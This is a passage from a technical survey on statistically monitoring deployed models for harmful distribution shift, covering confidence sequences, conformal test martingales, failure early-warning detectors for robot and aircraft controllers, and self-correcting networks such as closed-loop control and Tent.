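One solution is to divide the 5% among the tests, which leaves about 0.1% for each of 52 weekly tests. If monitoring has no end date, the operator can give the $i$-th test a share of $6/(\pi^2 i^2)$, which is 61% of the allowance for the first test and 15% for the second. These shares never add up to more than one, however long the monitoring lasts. But each test then needs much stronger evidence to raise an alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) shows that such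 corrections are needlessly strict, because they ignore how much data successive tests share.

### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new observation, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The operator can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop at any time.

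The shares above give a simple example. If $\hat e_t$ is the error rate on the first $t$ labelled cases, the following lower bound has at most a probability $\delta$ of ever exceeding the true error rate:

$$L_t = \hat e_t - \sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(\pi^2 t^2 / 6\delta\right)}{2t}}$$

The table shows how far this bound lies below the observed error rate when $\delta$ is 2.5%, compared with a similar bound for a single look:

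| Labelled cases | Single look | A look after every case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 25.9 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 9.5 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 3.4 points |

Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter sequences that take advantage of low variance in the errors. Their test works as follows:

1. Use labelled data from before deployment to compute an upper bound $U$ on the model's normal error rate.
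2. Choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest increase in the error rate that counts as harmless.
3. Update the lower bound $L_t$ on the error rate in use whenever a label arrives.
4. Raise an alarm if $L_t > U + \varepsilon$.

Suppose the model's error rate on 1,000 held-out cases is 10%, with an upper bound of 12.5%, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The alarm goes off once the lower bound on the error rate in use exceeds 17.5%, the sum of the upper bound and the tolerance. If the error rate in use is 30% from the first day, the simple bound above needs about 540 labels to trigger the alarm. If it is 20%, the bound needs about 19,000 labels, because 20% is only slightly above 17.5%.

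The tolerance keeps visible but harmless shifts from setting off the alarm. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted handwritten digits and set a tolerance of 10 points. The only distortion that consistently harmed the network was moving the digits within the image, which to a person is arguably the mildest. In another experiment, on photographs, only the densest of three fog levels was consistently harmful.

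The limit on false alarms holds for covariate, label and concept shift, and for data that keep changing, as long as the cases are independent and the loss has a fixed maximum. It does not restrict how long a real failure can go unnoticed. The test needs labels, so any delay in getting them delays the alarm by the same amount. The labelled cases also have to be representative. If a bank investigates only the payments its model has flagged, it will not learn about the fraud the model has missed.

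When conditions change over time, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent failure. If the error rate is 10% for 1,000 cases and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 600 cases to reach 17.5%, even before allowing for uncertainty. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore describe a version that starts a new test at every case. Its guarantee is weaker because it sets a minimum for the average time to a false alarm but doesn't limit the chance of ever having one.

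This kind of alarm confirms that the error rate has already risen by more than the tolerance. Like accuracy estimates, it therefore gives advance warning only of a slow decline.

### Estimated errors in place of labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the missing labels with a second model that predicts the first model's error on each input. They use the second model to flag inputs where a large error is likely, and track the share of flagged inputs with a confidence sequence. Averaging the predicted errors instead would work only if the predictions were accurate.

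The cutoffs are chosen on labelled data as the pair that catches the most large errors while keeping the share of wrong flags below 20%. The flags can be useful even when the second model is quite poor. In tests on four data sets, that model explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, yet the flags still caught between 40% and 90% of large errors.

Suppose the second model flags 20 of every 100 calibration cases as having large errors, and 17 of those flags are right and 3 are wrong. In use, it flags 35 of every 100 cases. If at most 3 of those 35 flags are wrong, at least 32 of every 100 new cases have large errors. This guarantee depends on the assumption that wrong flags do not become more common. If they have risen to 15 in every 100 cases, only 20 of the 35 flagged cases have large errors.

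Amoukou and colleagues checked the assumption and found that it held only about half the time. When it failed, the excess was often less than one percentage point. An excess of one point makes a 5-point tolerance work like a 4-point one, so small violations do little harm. But the operator can't measure the excess without labels.

In tests on 7,273 artificial shifts in tables of data about houses, bicycle hire, credit and health, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. The two results use different standards of harm, because a shift counted as harmful for a method if that method raised an alarm when given the true errors.

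Natural shifts were harder to detect. The researchers trained models on 2014 census data to predict whether a person in one US state earned more than $50,000, then applied them to other states and to later years. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. The shift began at case 3,300, and the alarm came 427 cases later on average. Averaging the predicted errors detected only 1% of the harmful shifts. These figures come from a more sensitive version of the test, whose guarantee covers only the large errors that the second model flags. This version may raise an alarm when errors move from unflagged to flagged inputs, even if the total stays the same.

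The method gives no warning under pure concept shift. It may raise a false alarm if many new inputs resemble difficult ones but the model handles them well.

Amoukou and colleagues note that any score correlated with error could replace the second model. For a calibrated two-class model, they suggest counting predictions with probabilities near 0.5. This count is a margin density, so the same procedure could control a margin monitor's rate of false alarms, under the same assumption about wrong flags.

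### Disagreement among plausible models

Models that fit the same training data equally well may still disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Nguyen and colleagues use this in Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). The last layer of their network produces a normal distribution for each logit instead of a single value. The monitor then works in four steps:

1. Take a batch of held-out inputs and record the model's usual answers.
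2. Draw logits from the distributions, convert them into probabilities, and draw an answer for each input from those probabilities. Repeat this to get many alternative sets of answers.
3. Find the share of inputs on which each set differs from the usual answers, and keep the largest share.
4. Repeat this for many held-out batches. In use, raise an alarm if the largest share for a new batch is among the top 10% of these reference values.

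This signal is closely related to confidence. Without temperature scaling, the chance that a sampled answer differs from the model's most likely answer is one minus the model's confidence. If average confidence falls from 90% to 80%, the expected disagreement rate doubles from 10% to 20%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The table shows how often it raised an alarm, with the standard deviation across ten runs. Detectron, an earlier method, trains new models during deployment to disagree with the original, and it needs access to the training data.

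| New data | Batch size | D3M | Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 10 | 38% ± 19 | 24% ± 4 |
| | 20 | 25% ± 28 | 57% ± 5 |
| | 50 | 69% ± 33 | 82% ± 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, collected again | 10 | 40% ± 10 | 37% ± 5 |
| | 20 | 45% ± 10 | 54% ± 5 |
| | 50 | 74% ± 12 | 83% ± 4 |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 10 | 89% ± 20 | 97% ± 2 |
| | 20 | 93% ± 5 | 100% ± 0 |
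| | 50 | 99% ± 2 | 96% ± 2 |

D3M detected the change in tissue images quickly, but its results on heart patients varied so much that one run is of little use for predicting another. Nguyen and colleagues report D3M averages only over runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on unshifted data. That limit applies to each batch, so the chance of a false alarm still grows with repeated testing. With 52 independent weekly batches and a 10% rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.6%.

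They also tested D3M on hospital records, with a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. The patient data changed over several years, but the model's performance hardly did. D3M raised few alarms, while monitors that measure the distance between distributions raised many. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the test data. As the share of older patients grew, the model's performance fell and D3M raised more alarms.

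The proof behind D3M assumes that the right answer to each input stays the same, which excludes concept shift. Under pure concept shift, D3M would raise alarms no more often than on unshifted data, however many answers were wrong. The proof also covers an idealised two-class version that searches all models fitting the training data, whereas the real monitor samples only some of them.

### Conformal prediction and test martingales

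Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It scores how poorly each answer fits an input, for example as one minus the probability the model gives that answer. The conformal p-value of an answer is roughly the share of labelled calibration cases whose right answers fit worse. For a 90% rate, the prediction set contains every answer with a p-value above 10%.

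The model gave the photograph a probability of 70.5% for "cat", 26.0% for "fox" and 3.5% for "dog", so the scores, one minus each probability, are 0.295, 0.740 and 0.965. If 60% of calibration cases score above 0.295, 12% above 0.740 and 2% above 0.965, the set contains "cat" and "fox". The 90% rate holds if the old and new data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. A shock such as the COVID-19 pandemic can break this condition.

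A conformal test martingale checks the condition by betting. When a label arrives, the monitor computes the p-value of the right answer. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and past values do not help to predict the next. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and can bet on low p-values by multiplying the stake by $1.5 - p$ after each case:

| Case | p-value of the right answer | Multiplier | Stake |
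|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 2.23 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 2.90 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 4.21 |

If p-values are evenly spread, the multiplier averages 1, so no betting strategy can increase the stake on average. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the monitoring lasts. In practice, monitors spread the stake across bets on low and high p-values.

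Podkopaev and Ramdas object that such a monitor detects changes whether or not they are harmful. In their simulations, a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one produced similar stakes. When a harmful shift was present from the start, the monitor had no earlier data for comparison and the stake did not grow. The stake can also shrink again once the monitor has processed enough shifted data that they no longer count as unusual.

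### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this objection by adjusting the p-values for changes in the inputs. It weights each calibration case in proportion to how much more or less common its kind of input has become. For example, if half of the calibration patients were young and now 80% of patients are, each young patient gets a weight of 1.6 and each old one 0.4. Suppose 10 of 50 young patients and 30 of 50 old ones have worse scores than a new patient. The p-value is about 0.40 without the weights and (10 × 1.6 + 30 × 0.4) / 100 = 0.28 with them.

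WATCH runs a betting monitor on these weighted p-values and another on the inputs alone. The input monitor determines when to start adjusting the weights, and the pair provides a rough diagnosis:

| Input monitor | Weighted monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Change | No alarm | Covariate shift that the weights can correct |
| Change | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| No change | Alarm | Concept shift |

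In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless covariate shift. An ordinary test martingale raised an alarm, while WATCH adjusted its weights and did not raise one. They also brightened photographs to different degrees, and WATCH raised an alarm only at the strongest setting.

For concept shift, they measured how many cases passed before each method raised an alarm:

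| Data | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

Both methods had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. But WATCH only has to show that the scores have changed, while the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas has to show that more prediction sets miss the right answer. With a weaker guarantee, an average of 20,000 cases before a false alarm, the gap in delay nearly disappeared for medical spending (102 and 111 cases) and bicycle hire (156 and 154), but remained larger for superconductors (143 and 193).

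WATCH limits false alarms as long as the relationship between inputs and correct answers hasn't changed and the weights are correct. Poor weights alone may therefore trigger an alarm. Earlier versions of the paper left out a condition that the general theorem needs, though the covariate-shift test used in the experiments meets it automatically.

The method can also fail to raise an alarm when a model's accuracy falls below the operator's limit. If difficult patients become more common but the calibration data include enough of them, the weights account for the extra errors, and the prediction sets grow without triggering an alarm. Like the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, WATCH needs labels.

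### Logit-gap tests

The simplest alternative is to test whether margins are smaller than they were on the training data. *How to*, a guide to monitoring model confidence, does this for a credit model trained on customers with high external credit scores and applied to customers with low ones. The average logit gap, which for two classes is proportional to the observed margin, rose from 1.81 to 2.14. A test for lower confidence gave a p-value of 1.0000, so it raised no alarm. Yet the predicted risk of default had risen sharply, because the model was confidently predicting that more customers would default. This harms the lender's business, but the guide does not report whether the model's accuracy changed.

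The earlier clinic example, in which fevers become more common for one of three reasons, shows the opposite error, along with the limits of the other methods. The influenza model's accuracy was 80% before the change. With enough patients and a tolerance of 5 points, the methods would typically respond as follows:

| Method | New appointment policy (77% accuracy) | Influenza wave (88%) | New virus (35%) |
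|---|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| WATCH | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Logit-gap test | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

The logit-gap test raises an alarm in all three cases because the model is less confident about patients with a fever. The methods of Amoukou et al. and Nguyen et al. also can't distinguish the cases, since the inputs are the same. WATCH raises an alarm during the influenza wave, although the model has improved, because the meaning of a fever has changed. With the new virus, both of its monitors would respond, so its rule would attribute the change to an extreme covariate shift when the more serious cause is a concept shift.

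*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends separate tests for a change in the data and for a loss of performance. It cites a review that found post-deployment monitoring plans for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. At the clinic, a margin alarm could serve as the first test and laboratory results as the second. To catch pure concept shift, the clinic would also have to test a small random sample of patients when margins look normal.

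## Warnings before failure in aircraft and robot controllers

A detector can limit false alarms and still raise true alarms too late. Measuring lead time, the time between an alarm and the failure, requires knowing when the system failed, and a classifier whose accuracy slowly declines may have no clear moment of failure. The moment a controller fails is often obvious, as when an aircraft leaves the runway or a robot drops a cup. Experiments with controllers therefore provide some of the most direct measurements of lead time, although few of them involve margins.

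### A simulated aircraft at dusk

In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) simulated an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line, and a controller steers to reduce it. The network had learned only from images taken between 8 am and noon. In evening tests, the aircraft consistently failed to taxi down the runway after about 6:20 pm.

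Their detector tests whether new images differ from old ones:

1. Train a small network, the recency classifier, to tell which of two images is newer.
2. After each taxi run, pair one image from the run with one held back from the original data, and let the classifier pick the newer one.
3. Raise a stake if the classifier is right and lower it if it is wrong.
4. Add the new image to the training data, update the classifier, and repeat.

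If nothing has changed, any classifier is right half the time. The stake is a test martingale, like those in the previous section. After $n$ guesses, of which $S_n$ were right, it is

$$M_n = \frac{e^{S_n}}{\left(\frac{1+e}{2}\right)^n}$$

Each right guess multiplies the stake by 1.46, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. Raising the alarm when the stake reaches 100 keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 1%, but even a perfect classifier needs 13 guesses to reach that stake. In 100 trials the alarm came after 14.45 runs on average, so the classifier was rarely wrong, even though images from just after 5 pm look much like earlier ones to a person.

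Luo and colleagues compared the detector with an older martingale monitor, which uses distances between the images themselves, and with their own modification of it, which uses a pretrained network's features:

| What the monitor uses | Average alarm | Relative to failure | Shifts missed in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses about which image is newer | 5:12 pm | 68 minutes before | 0 |
| Distances between images in a pretrained network's features | 5:30 pm | 50 minutes before | 1 |
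| Distances between the images themselves | 7:25 pm | 65 minutes after | 34 |

All three monitors compare images with earlier images and ignore the steering network's output, so none of their signals is a margin. The network has no margin to monitor because it outputs a distance rather than a choice between classes.

The monitors also could not react to the aircraft veering off course. Luo and colleagues recorded the test images while the simulator's true position data steered the aircraft, so it stayed on course even in the dark. Consistent failure began at 6:20 pm, but occasional failures may have begun earlier.

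### Gradual and sudden changes

Dusk suits this kind of detector because the light changes long before the controller fails. The test began at 5 pm, which left 80 minutes to collect evidence before the failure. The simulation had 361 taxi runs between 5 and 10 pm, or about one every 50 seconds. The detector needs at least 13 runs, so if the aircraft had taxied less often than about every six minutes, the controller would have failed before any alarm. The 68-minute warning therefore depended on how often the aircraft taxied as well as on the method.

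A second test had no gradual decline. Luo and colleagues changed the camera's angle, as if something had knocked it askew, and the controller consistently failed. The detector never missed this shift, but it took 21.8 runs on average to raise an alarm, and an aircraft relying on that camera could have failed about 20 times by then.

Luo and colleagues therefore recommend the detector mainly for gradual shifts. It can help with a rapid shift if many robots collect data at once and the shift does not cause immediate failure. They give the example of a bolt that slowly loosens but keeps working until it falls out. Tracking only successful operation would show no decline before the failure, but monitoring the bolt's condition could reveal one.

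They also tested the detector on a robot that floats over a granite table and steers by camera towards a docking target. After each docking, they covered a little more of the target with a white strip to imitate chipped paint. The detector raised an alarm at episode 21, nine episodes before the robot first failed at episode 30. The other two monitors raised no alarm before the failure. This early warning on real hardware is encouraging, but the change was again gradual, and the result comes from a single reported sequence.

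The amount of warning to expect from another shift is unknown. Luo and colleagues state that no detector can guarantee how quickly it will detect a shift that may take any form, because an adversary could always choose one that evades it. They consider such adversarial shifts unlikely in practice, but delays also varied widely for ordinary corruptions of small photographs. The detector needed 21 images to detect a change in brightness and 313 to detect file compression.

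Hindy and colleagues, who extended this detector to diagnose shifts, also tested whether its alarms prevent failures. They simulated 1,000 iterations of taxiing, with shifts at random times, and repaired the system after each alarm by replacing the camera or retraining the network. The aircraft never crashed, whereas with scheduled maintenance every 50 or 100 iterations it crashed between 3.5 and 5.6 times on average. A shift could cause a crash within 45 iterations. In a separate test, the alarms came after about 15 iterations for a degrading camera and 22 for a new airport.

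This is a complete repair loop with enough lead time, but under favourable conditions. The researchers had designed one monitor for each kind of shift they introduced. They also gradually increased the camera noise in the detection test, so the alarm came at less than a third of the final noise level.

### Internal signals in a robot arm

Luo and colleagues measured lead time across many runs, but preventing a robot from dropping a cup requires a warning within a single run. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) looks for such a warning in OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

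They ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, with 20 attempts at each. It succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts with unaltered images and in 17 of 100 with a black rectangle over part of each image. They then fitted a probe, a simple classifier whose input is one layer's activations (the numbers a network computes internally). They trained it to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure and tested it on the last 15.

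The best probe had an AUROC of 0.972. Given one step from shortly before a failure and one from elsewhere in the failed attempts, it scored the first higher about 97% of the time. A second monitor slightly altered the image several times and measured how much the robot's chosen actions varied. Its AUROC was 0.496, no better than chance. When Mahato and Ren applied the probe unchanged to attempts with a jittering camera, its AUROC fell to 0.689.

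A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms, because AUROC does not account for how rare the steps before a failure are. Suppose an attempt has 500 steps and 15 of them lie just before the failure. A threshold that flags 14 of these and 5% of the other 485 steps produces about 24 wrong flags, so only 37% of flags are correct. In the experiment, the probe produced 3.32 warnings per attempt with unaltered images. Some may have been justified, since the robot often failed on those images too. Mahato and Ren also chose a loose threshold, set so that 5% of the scores from unaltered images would exceed it.

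The probe's main weakness is that Mahato and Ren fitted and tested it on nearly the same attempts. Both sets used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed (the number that fixes the simulator's random choices), so each test attempt began exactly like one the probe had learned from, with the same changes to the images. The probe may have recognised the attempt rather than signs of failure that would also appear in other attempts. Mahato and Ren therefore describe the result as retrospective, meaning it shows that the activations before these failures differ from the others, but not that the probe can predict failures in new attempts.

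The failure times are also uncertain. A program logged a failure when the robot grasped the wrong object, dropped one or stopped making progress, and nobody checked these times by hand. If none of these events occurred, the program recorded the end of the attempt as the failure time, so a probe that tracks only elapsed time could do well on such cases. OpenVLA never failed in 100 attempts with altered colours, which is hard to reconcile with 43 failures on unaltered images.

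Mahato and Ren also recorded lead times in a test where each warning briefly replaced the robot's action with a dummy one:

| Monitor | AUROC | Lead time in steps | Warnings per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, layer 16 | 0.815 | 182 | 10.02 |
| Probe, layer 8 | 0.811 | 164 | 6.51 |
| Probe, layer 10 | 0.557 | 335 | 3.28 |
| Difference between average failed and successful attempts, layer 16 | 0.612 | 375 | 6.48 |

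Lead time alone is a poor measure, as these figures show. The probe at layer 10 hardly beat chance, yet its lead was about twice as long as those of the better probes. All the leads also far exceed the 20 steps the probes had learned to recognise. Frequent warnings at roughly random times would produce the same pattern.

### Confidence in robot actions

OpenVLA selects its movements as tokens, much as a language model selects words, so it has logits and margins. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) tested a measure closely related to the margin, the probability of the selected tokens. On tasks held out from the detectors' training, the probability of the least likely selected token separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.54 for OpenVLA and 0.69 for another model, π0-FAST. A token with a high probability always has a wide margin, so these results are discouraging for margin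 monitors in robots.

A likely reason is that a robot can be confident about the wrong movement. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, OpenVLA fails to grasp an object but still makes the placing movement.

Their own detector, SAFE, uses the model's internal features, as the probe of Mahato and Ren does. Unlike that probe, it faced tasks it had not learned from. Gu and colleagues trained it on successful and failed attempts at some tasks and tested it on others, with these results:

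| Signal | OpenVLA, new tasks | π0-FAST, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely token | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Distance from features of past successes and failures | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| SAFE, simpler version | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| SAFE, version with memory of earlier steps | 0.72 | 0.84 |

These scores measure detection rather than early warning because each uses the highest value from the whole attempt, including the time after the failure. Gu and colleagues also marked by hand when each failure occurred, and they conclude from a comparison of average times that SAFE can "potentially" raise an alarm before the failure. But in their two examples of failures on a real robot, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its grip.

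### Thresholds in new conditions

SAFE needs examples of failure, which are unavailable for failures that nobody foresaw. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces FAIL-Detect, a detector trained only on successful attempts. Its most reliable version learns which camera views and robot positions are typical of successful attempts and gives unusual ones a high score. The alarm threshold changes during an attempt, because a score that is normal during a grasp may be unusual at the start.

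Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the failures that the detector flags and the successes that it does not flag. The best version in each test averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best version was chosen after the tests.

Detection times were measured from the start of the attempt, so the results don't show how long before the failure each alarm came. Most alarms came before a successful attempt would have ended, which is early enough to save time but may be too late to prevent the failure. In the examples, the score jumped when a part slipped from the gripper or both arms dropped a hammer.

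Thresholds were less reliable in new conditions. In simulation, Xu and colleagues raised the camera by 10 centimetres during the attempt, and thresholds from normal conditions still worked. They also tested two changes on real robots. In a folding task, they crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it. In a task where the robot cleaned up a spill, they gave it a green towel after training it only with white and grey ones. With thresholds from normal conditions, several versions flagged most attempts, including successful ones. Setting new thresholds from successful attempts in the changed conditions helped, but an operator doesn't have any of these immediately after a shock.

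*SAFECAST* (2026) describes how detectors like SAFE raise alarms late or not at all when the images or instructions change, because their thresholds were set under familiar conditions. It adds deliberately altered attempts to the data used to train the detector and set its thresholds. This prepares the detector for similar alterations, but not necessarily for others.

A detector also has to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA under seven kinds of change, including different lighting, camera positions and wording. It succeeded in 751 of 1,400 attempts, so an alarm for every unfamiliar input would have been wrong more than half the time. Their system identifies the kind of change, then predicts the outcome from the robot's movements and the model's internal activations. After 60 of a possible 220 actions, it predicted failure on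 held-out tasks with an AUROC of 0.85.

This is closer to a forecast, because it concerns the outcome of an attempt still under way. But the robot may already have made the decisive mistake by the 60th action. The system also assigns every change to one of the seven kinds it has learned, so it has no category for a shock.

### Alarms before the mistake

Some newer monitors are designed specifically to warn before a mistake happens. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts the consequences of a proposed action before the robot carries it out. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* that earlier studies rarely checked whether alarms came before the failure. They used an AI model to mark when each mistake became apparent in videos of failed attempts, then counted only alarms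 at or before that moment.

Like SAFE, their detector, VLA-TuG, uses internal features, but it learns only from the part of a failed attempt before the mistake. Training on later steps might teach it what a failed attempt looks like instead of what leads to one. The table shows the share of failures that each detector caught in time, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 40% of successful attempts. An alarm that went off at random, equally often in failed and successful attempts, would score about 20%.

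| Detector | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new skills | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 67.8% | 39.0% | 47.6% | 25.8% |
| SAFE, with memory | 62.5% | 30.1% | 44.5% | 25.1% |
| SAFE, simpler version | 56.8% | 23.5% | 40.1% | 20.2% |
| Distance between features (Mahalanobis) | 71.2% | 15.9% | 43.0% | 19.6% |
| Consistency of successive actions (STAC) | 24.6% | 21.5% | – | – |

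All five detectors did worse on new skills, and on the real robot even the best did only slightly better than chance on new tasks. The distance-based detector was the best on familiar simulated tasks but the worst on new skills. An operator who chose a detector by its performance on familiar tasks could therefore pick the one least able to warn of failure on new ones.

Podolinsky and colleagues also tried to guarantee both a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum rate of failures caught in time. Their procedure sets a threshold only if the calibration data support both guarantees, and in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments it set none. In the other experiments, both guarantees held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of these experiments, depending on the chosen rates, and the minimum for timely alarms held in 57% to 90%. An older way of setting thresholds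 kept false alarms within the limit in at most 21% of experiments.

This measure counts an alarm as timely even if it comes at the moment of the mistake, so a timely alarm may leave no time to act. VLA-TuG updates its score once per planning step, which lasts 0.4 seconds in simulation. In demonstrations, Podolinsky and colleagues used the alarm to pause the robot and move its gripper towards the right place, and the robot then completed the task. They did not measure how often this works.

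## Models that repair themselves while in use

Some models correct themselves while making predictions, without labels or human help. By contrast, a robot that pauses after an alarm and moves its gripper back into place relies on a correction that someone prepared. Self-correction avoids the delay of diagnosis and retraining, which matters most when a shock comes without warning. However, the same outputs that a margin monitor uses also determine the repair.

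### Correcting internal states

Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, add a control loop to an image network after training. They borrowed the idea from chip design, where sensors and a controller on the chip compensate for manufacturing flaws. In their terms, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next are the network's state. The loop works as follows:

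1. Before deployment, train autoencoders on ordinary images. An autoencoder compresses a state and then reconstructs it, and it does this well only for typical states.
2. In use, measure the distance between each state $x_t$ and its reconstruction.
3. Add a correction $u_t$ to each state, chosen to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_t \left( \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f_t(x_t+u_t)\rVert^2 + \tfrac{c}{2}\lVert u_t\rVert^2 \right)$$

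4. Compute the answer from the corrected states.

The first term is the remaining distance from a typical state, and the second penalises large corrections. Neither term depends on the right answer, which is unknown while the model is in use. The network's weights stay the same, so a bad correction for one photograph does not affect the next.

In theory, this helps by increasing the input margin, the smallest change to an input that alters the answer. Suppose ordinary images are points on a horizontal line, with one class at (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0), and the classifier answers according to the sign of $x + 3y$. It gets both classes right, but its boundary passes within 0.32 of each point. An attacker can move (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.4), where the score is −0.3 and the answer is wrong. The loop moves the point back to the horizontal line at (0.9, 0), which corrects the answer. With this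 correction, an attacker has to move a point by at least 1 to change the answer, about three times as far as before.

Chen and colleagues prove a general version for randomly oriented flat boundaries. If the data vary in only $r$ of $d$ dimensions, the uncorrected margin is on average at most $\sqrt{r/d}$ times the corrected one. For 10 dimensions out of 1,000, that factor is a tenth. But the loop can't undo changes along the line. If such a change moves (1, 0) to (−0.2, 0), the result looks like an ordinary image of the other class, and the loop leaves it there.

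The researchers tested the loop with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, under three different limits on the change to an image. Each cell shows accuracy without and with the loop:

| Network | No attack | Limit on each pixel | Limit on Euclidean distance | Limit on summed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ten classes | 94.7% → 92.8% | 0% → 63.9% | 0% → 82.1% | 0% → 75.8% |
| ResNet-18 trained to resist per-pixel attacks, ten classes | 82.4% → 87.5% | 48.7% → 66.6% | 58.8% → 79.9% | 9.9% → 42.9% |
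| Wide ResNet-28-10 with the same training, hundred classes | 57.0% → 56.8% | 25.0% → 30.8% | 29.5% → 39.2% | 3.2% → 16.4% |
| EfficientNet-b0, 200 classes | 57.7% → 59.9% | 0.2% → 46.1% | 1.7% → 49.9% | 5.9% → 50.4% |

The second row shows why it is useful for a repair not to assume a particular attack. The network trained against per-pixel attacks had only 9.9% accuracy when the attack was limited by summed change instead, and the loop raised this to 42.9%. The loop's autoencoders were trained only on ordinary images, and the same set was used for all five network designs in the ten-class tests.

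But the attacker in these tests knew the network but not the loop. When Chen and colleagues gave the attacker access to both, the gains on three attack-resistant networks shrank to between 0.03 and 0.65 percentage points, even though the autoencoders had now learned from attacked images too. ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack, for example, rose from 48.72% to 48.77%. The large gains in the table therefore show that the loop removes changes designed to fool the network without the loop. The loop may cope better with fog and worn cameras, since their effects aren't designed to defeat it, but Chen and colleagues tested only attacks.

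The loop also depends on a good model of ordinary images. With a less suitable autoencoder, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 83.0% on unaltered ten-class images and from 63.9% to 40.3% under per-pixel attack. An operator should record the size of the corrections as well as the final margins, because a successful correction makes the margins look normal even though the inputs are still unusual.

### Lower entropy and wider margins

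Test-time adaptation instead changes the network's weights, using unlabelled inputs as they arrive. Many later methods build on the one in *Tent* (2020). For each batch of inputs, it computes the entropy $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ and changes the weights slightly to lower it. ATC used the negative of this entropy as a score. Lowering the entropy makes the model more confident, which is meant to help because confident answers are more often right.

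Tent updates few parameters. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which standardise each feature's mean and spread, then multiply the feature by a learned scale and add a learned shift. Tent recomputes the mean and spread from the current batch and uses the entropy to adjust only the scale and shift.

With two classes, entropy depends only on the observed margin $m$. The confidence is $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the slope of the entropy is

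$$\frac{dH}{dm} = -m\,p\,(1-p).$$

This is negative for every positive margin, so widening the margin always lowers the entropy, whichever answer is right. Suppose a model answers "cat" for two photographs, one of a cat and one of a fox, and adaptation widens both margins from 1 to 3:

| Photograph | Observed margin | Signed margin | Confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 → 3 | +1 → +3 | 73% → 95% | 0.58 → 0.19 |
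| Fox | 1 → 3 | −1 → −3 | 73% → 95% | 0.58 → 0.19 |

The loop has made the right answer safer, but it has also made the wrong one harder to detect. Because all inputs to a real network share the parameters that Tent adjusts, widening most margins can push other inputs across the decision boundary, which corrects some answers and makes others wrong.

Minimising entropy can move the decision boundary so far from the data that the classifier gives every input the same answer, even when no shift has occurred. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024) show this in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* with two equally common classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with means −1 and +1 and standard deviation 1. The best boundary is at 0, where accuracy is 84%. If the boundary moves to 5, for example, accuracy falls to 50%, but the mean observed margin rises from about 2.3 to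 10.

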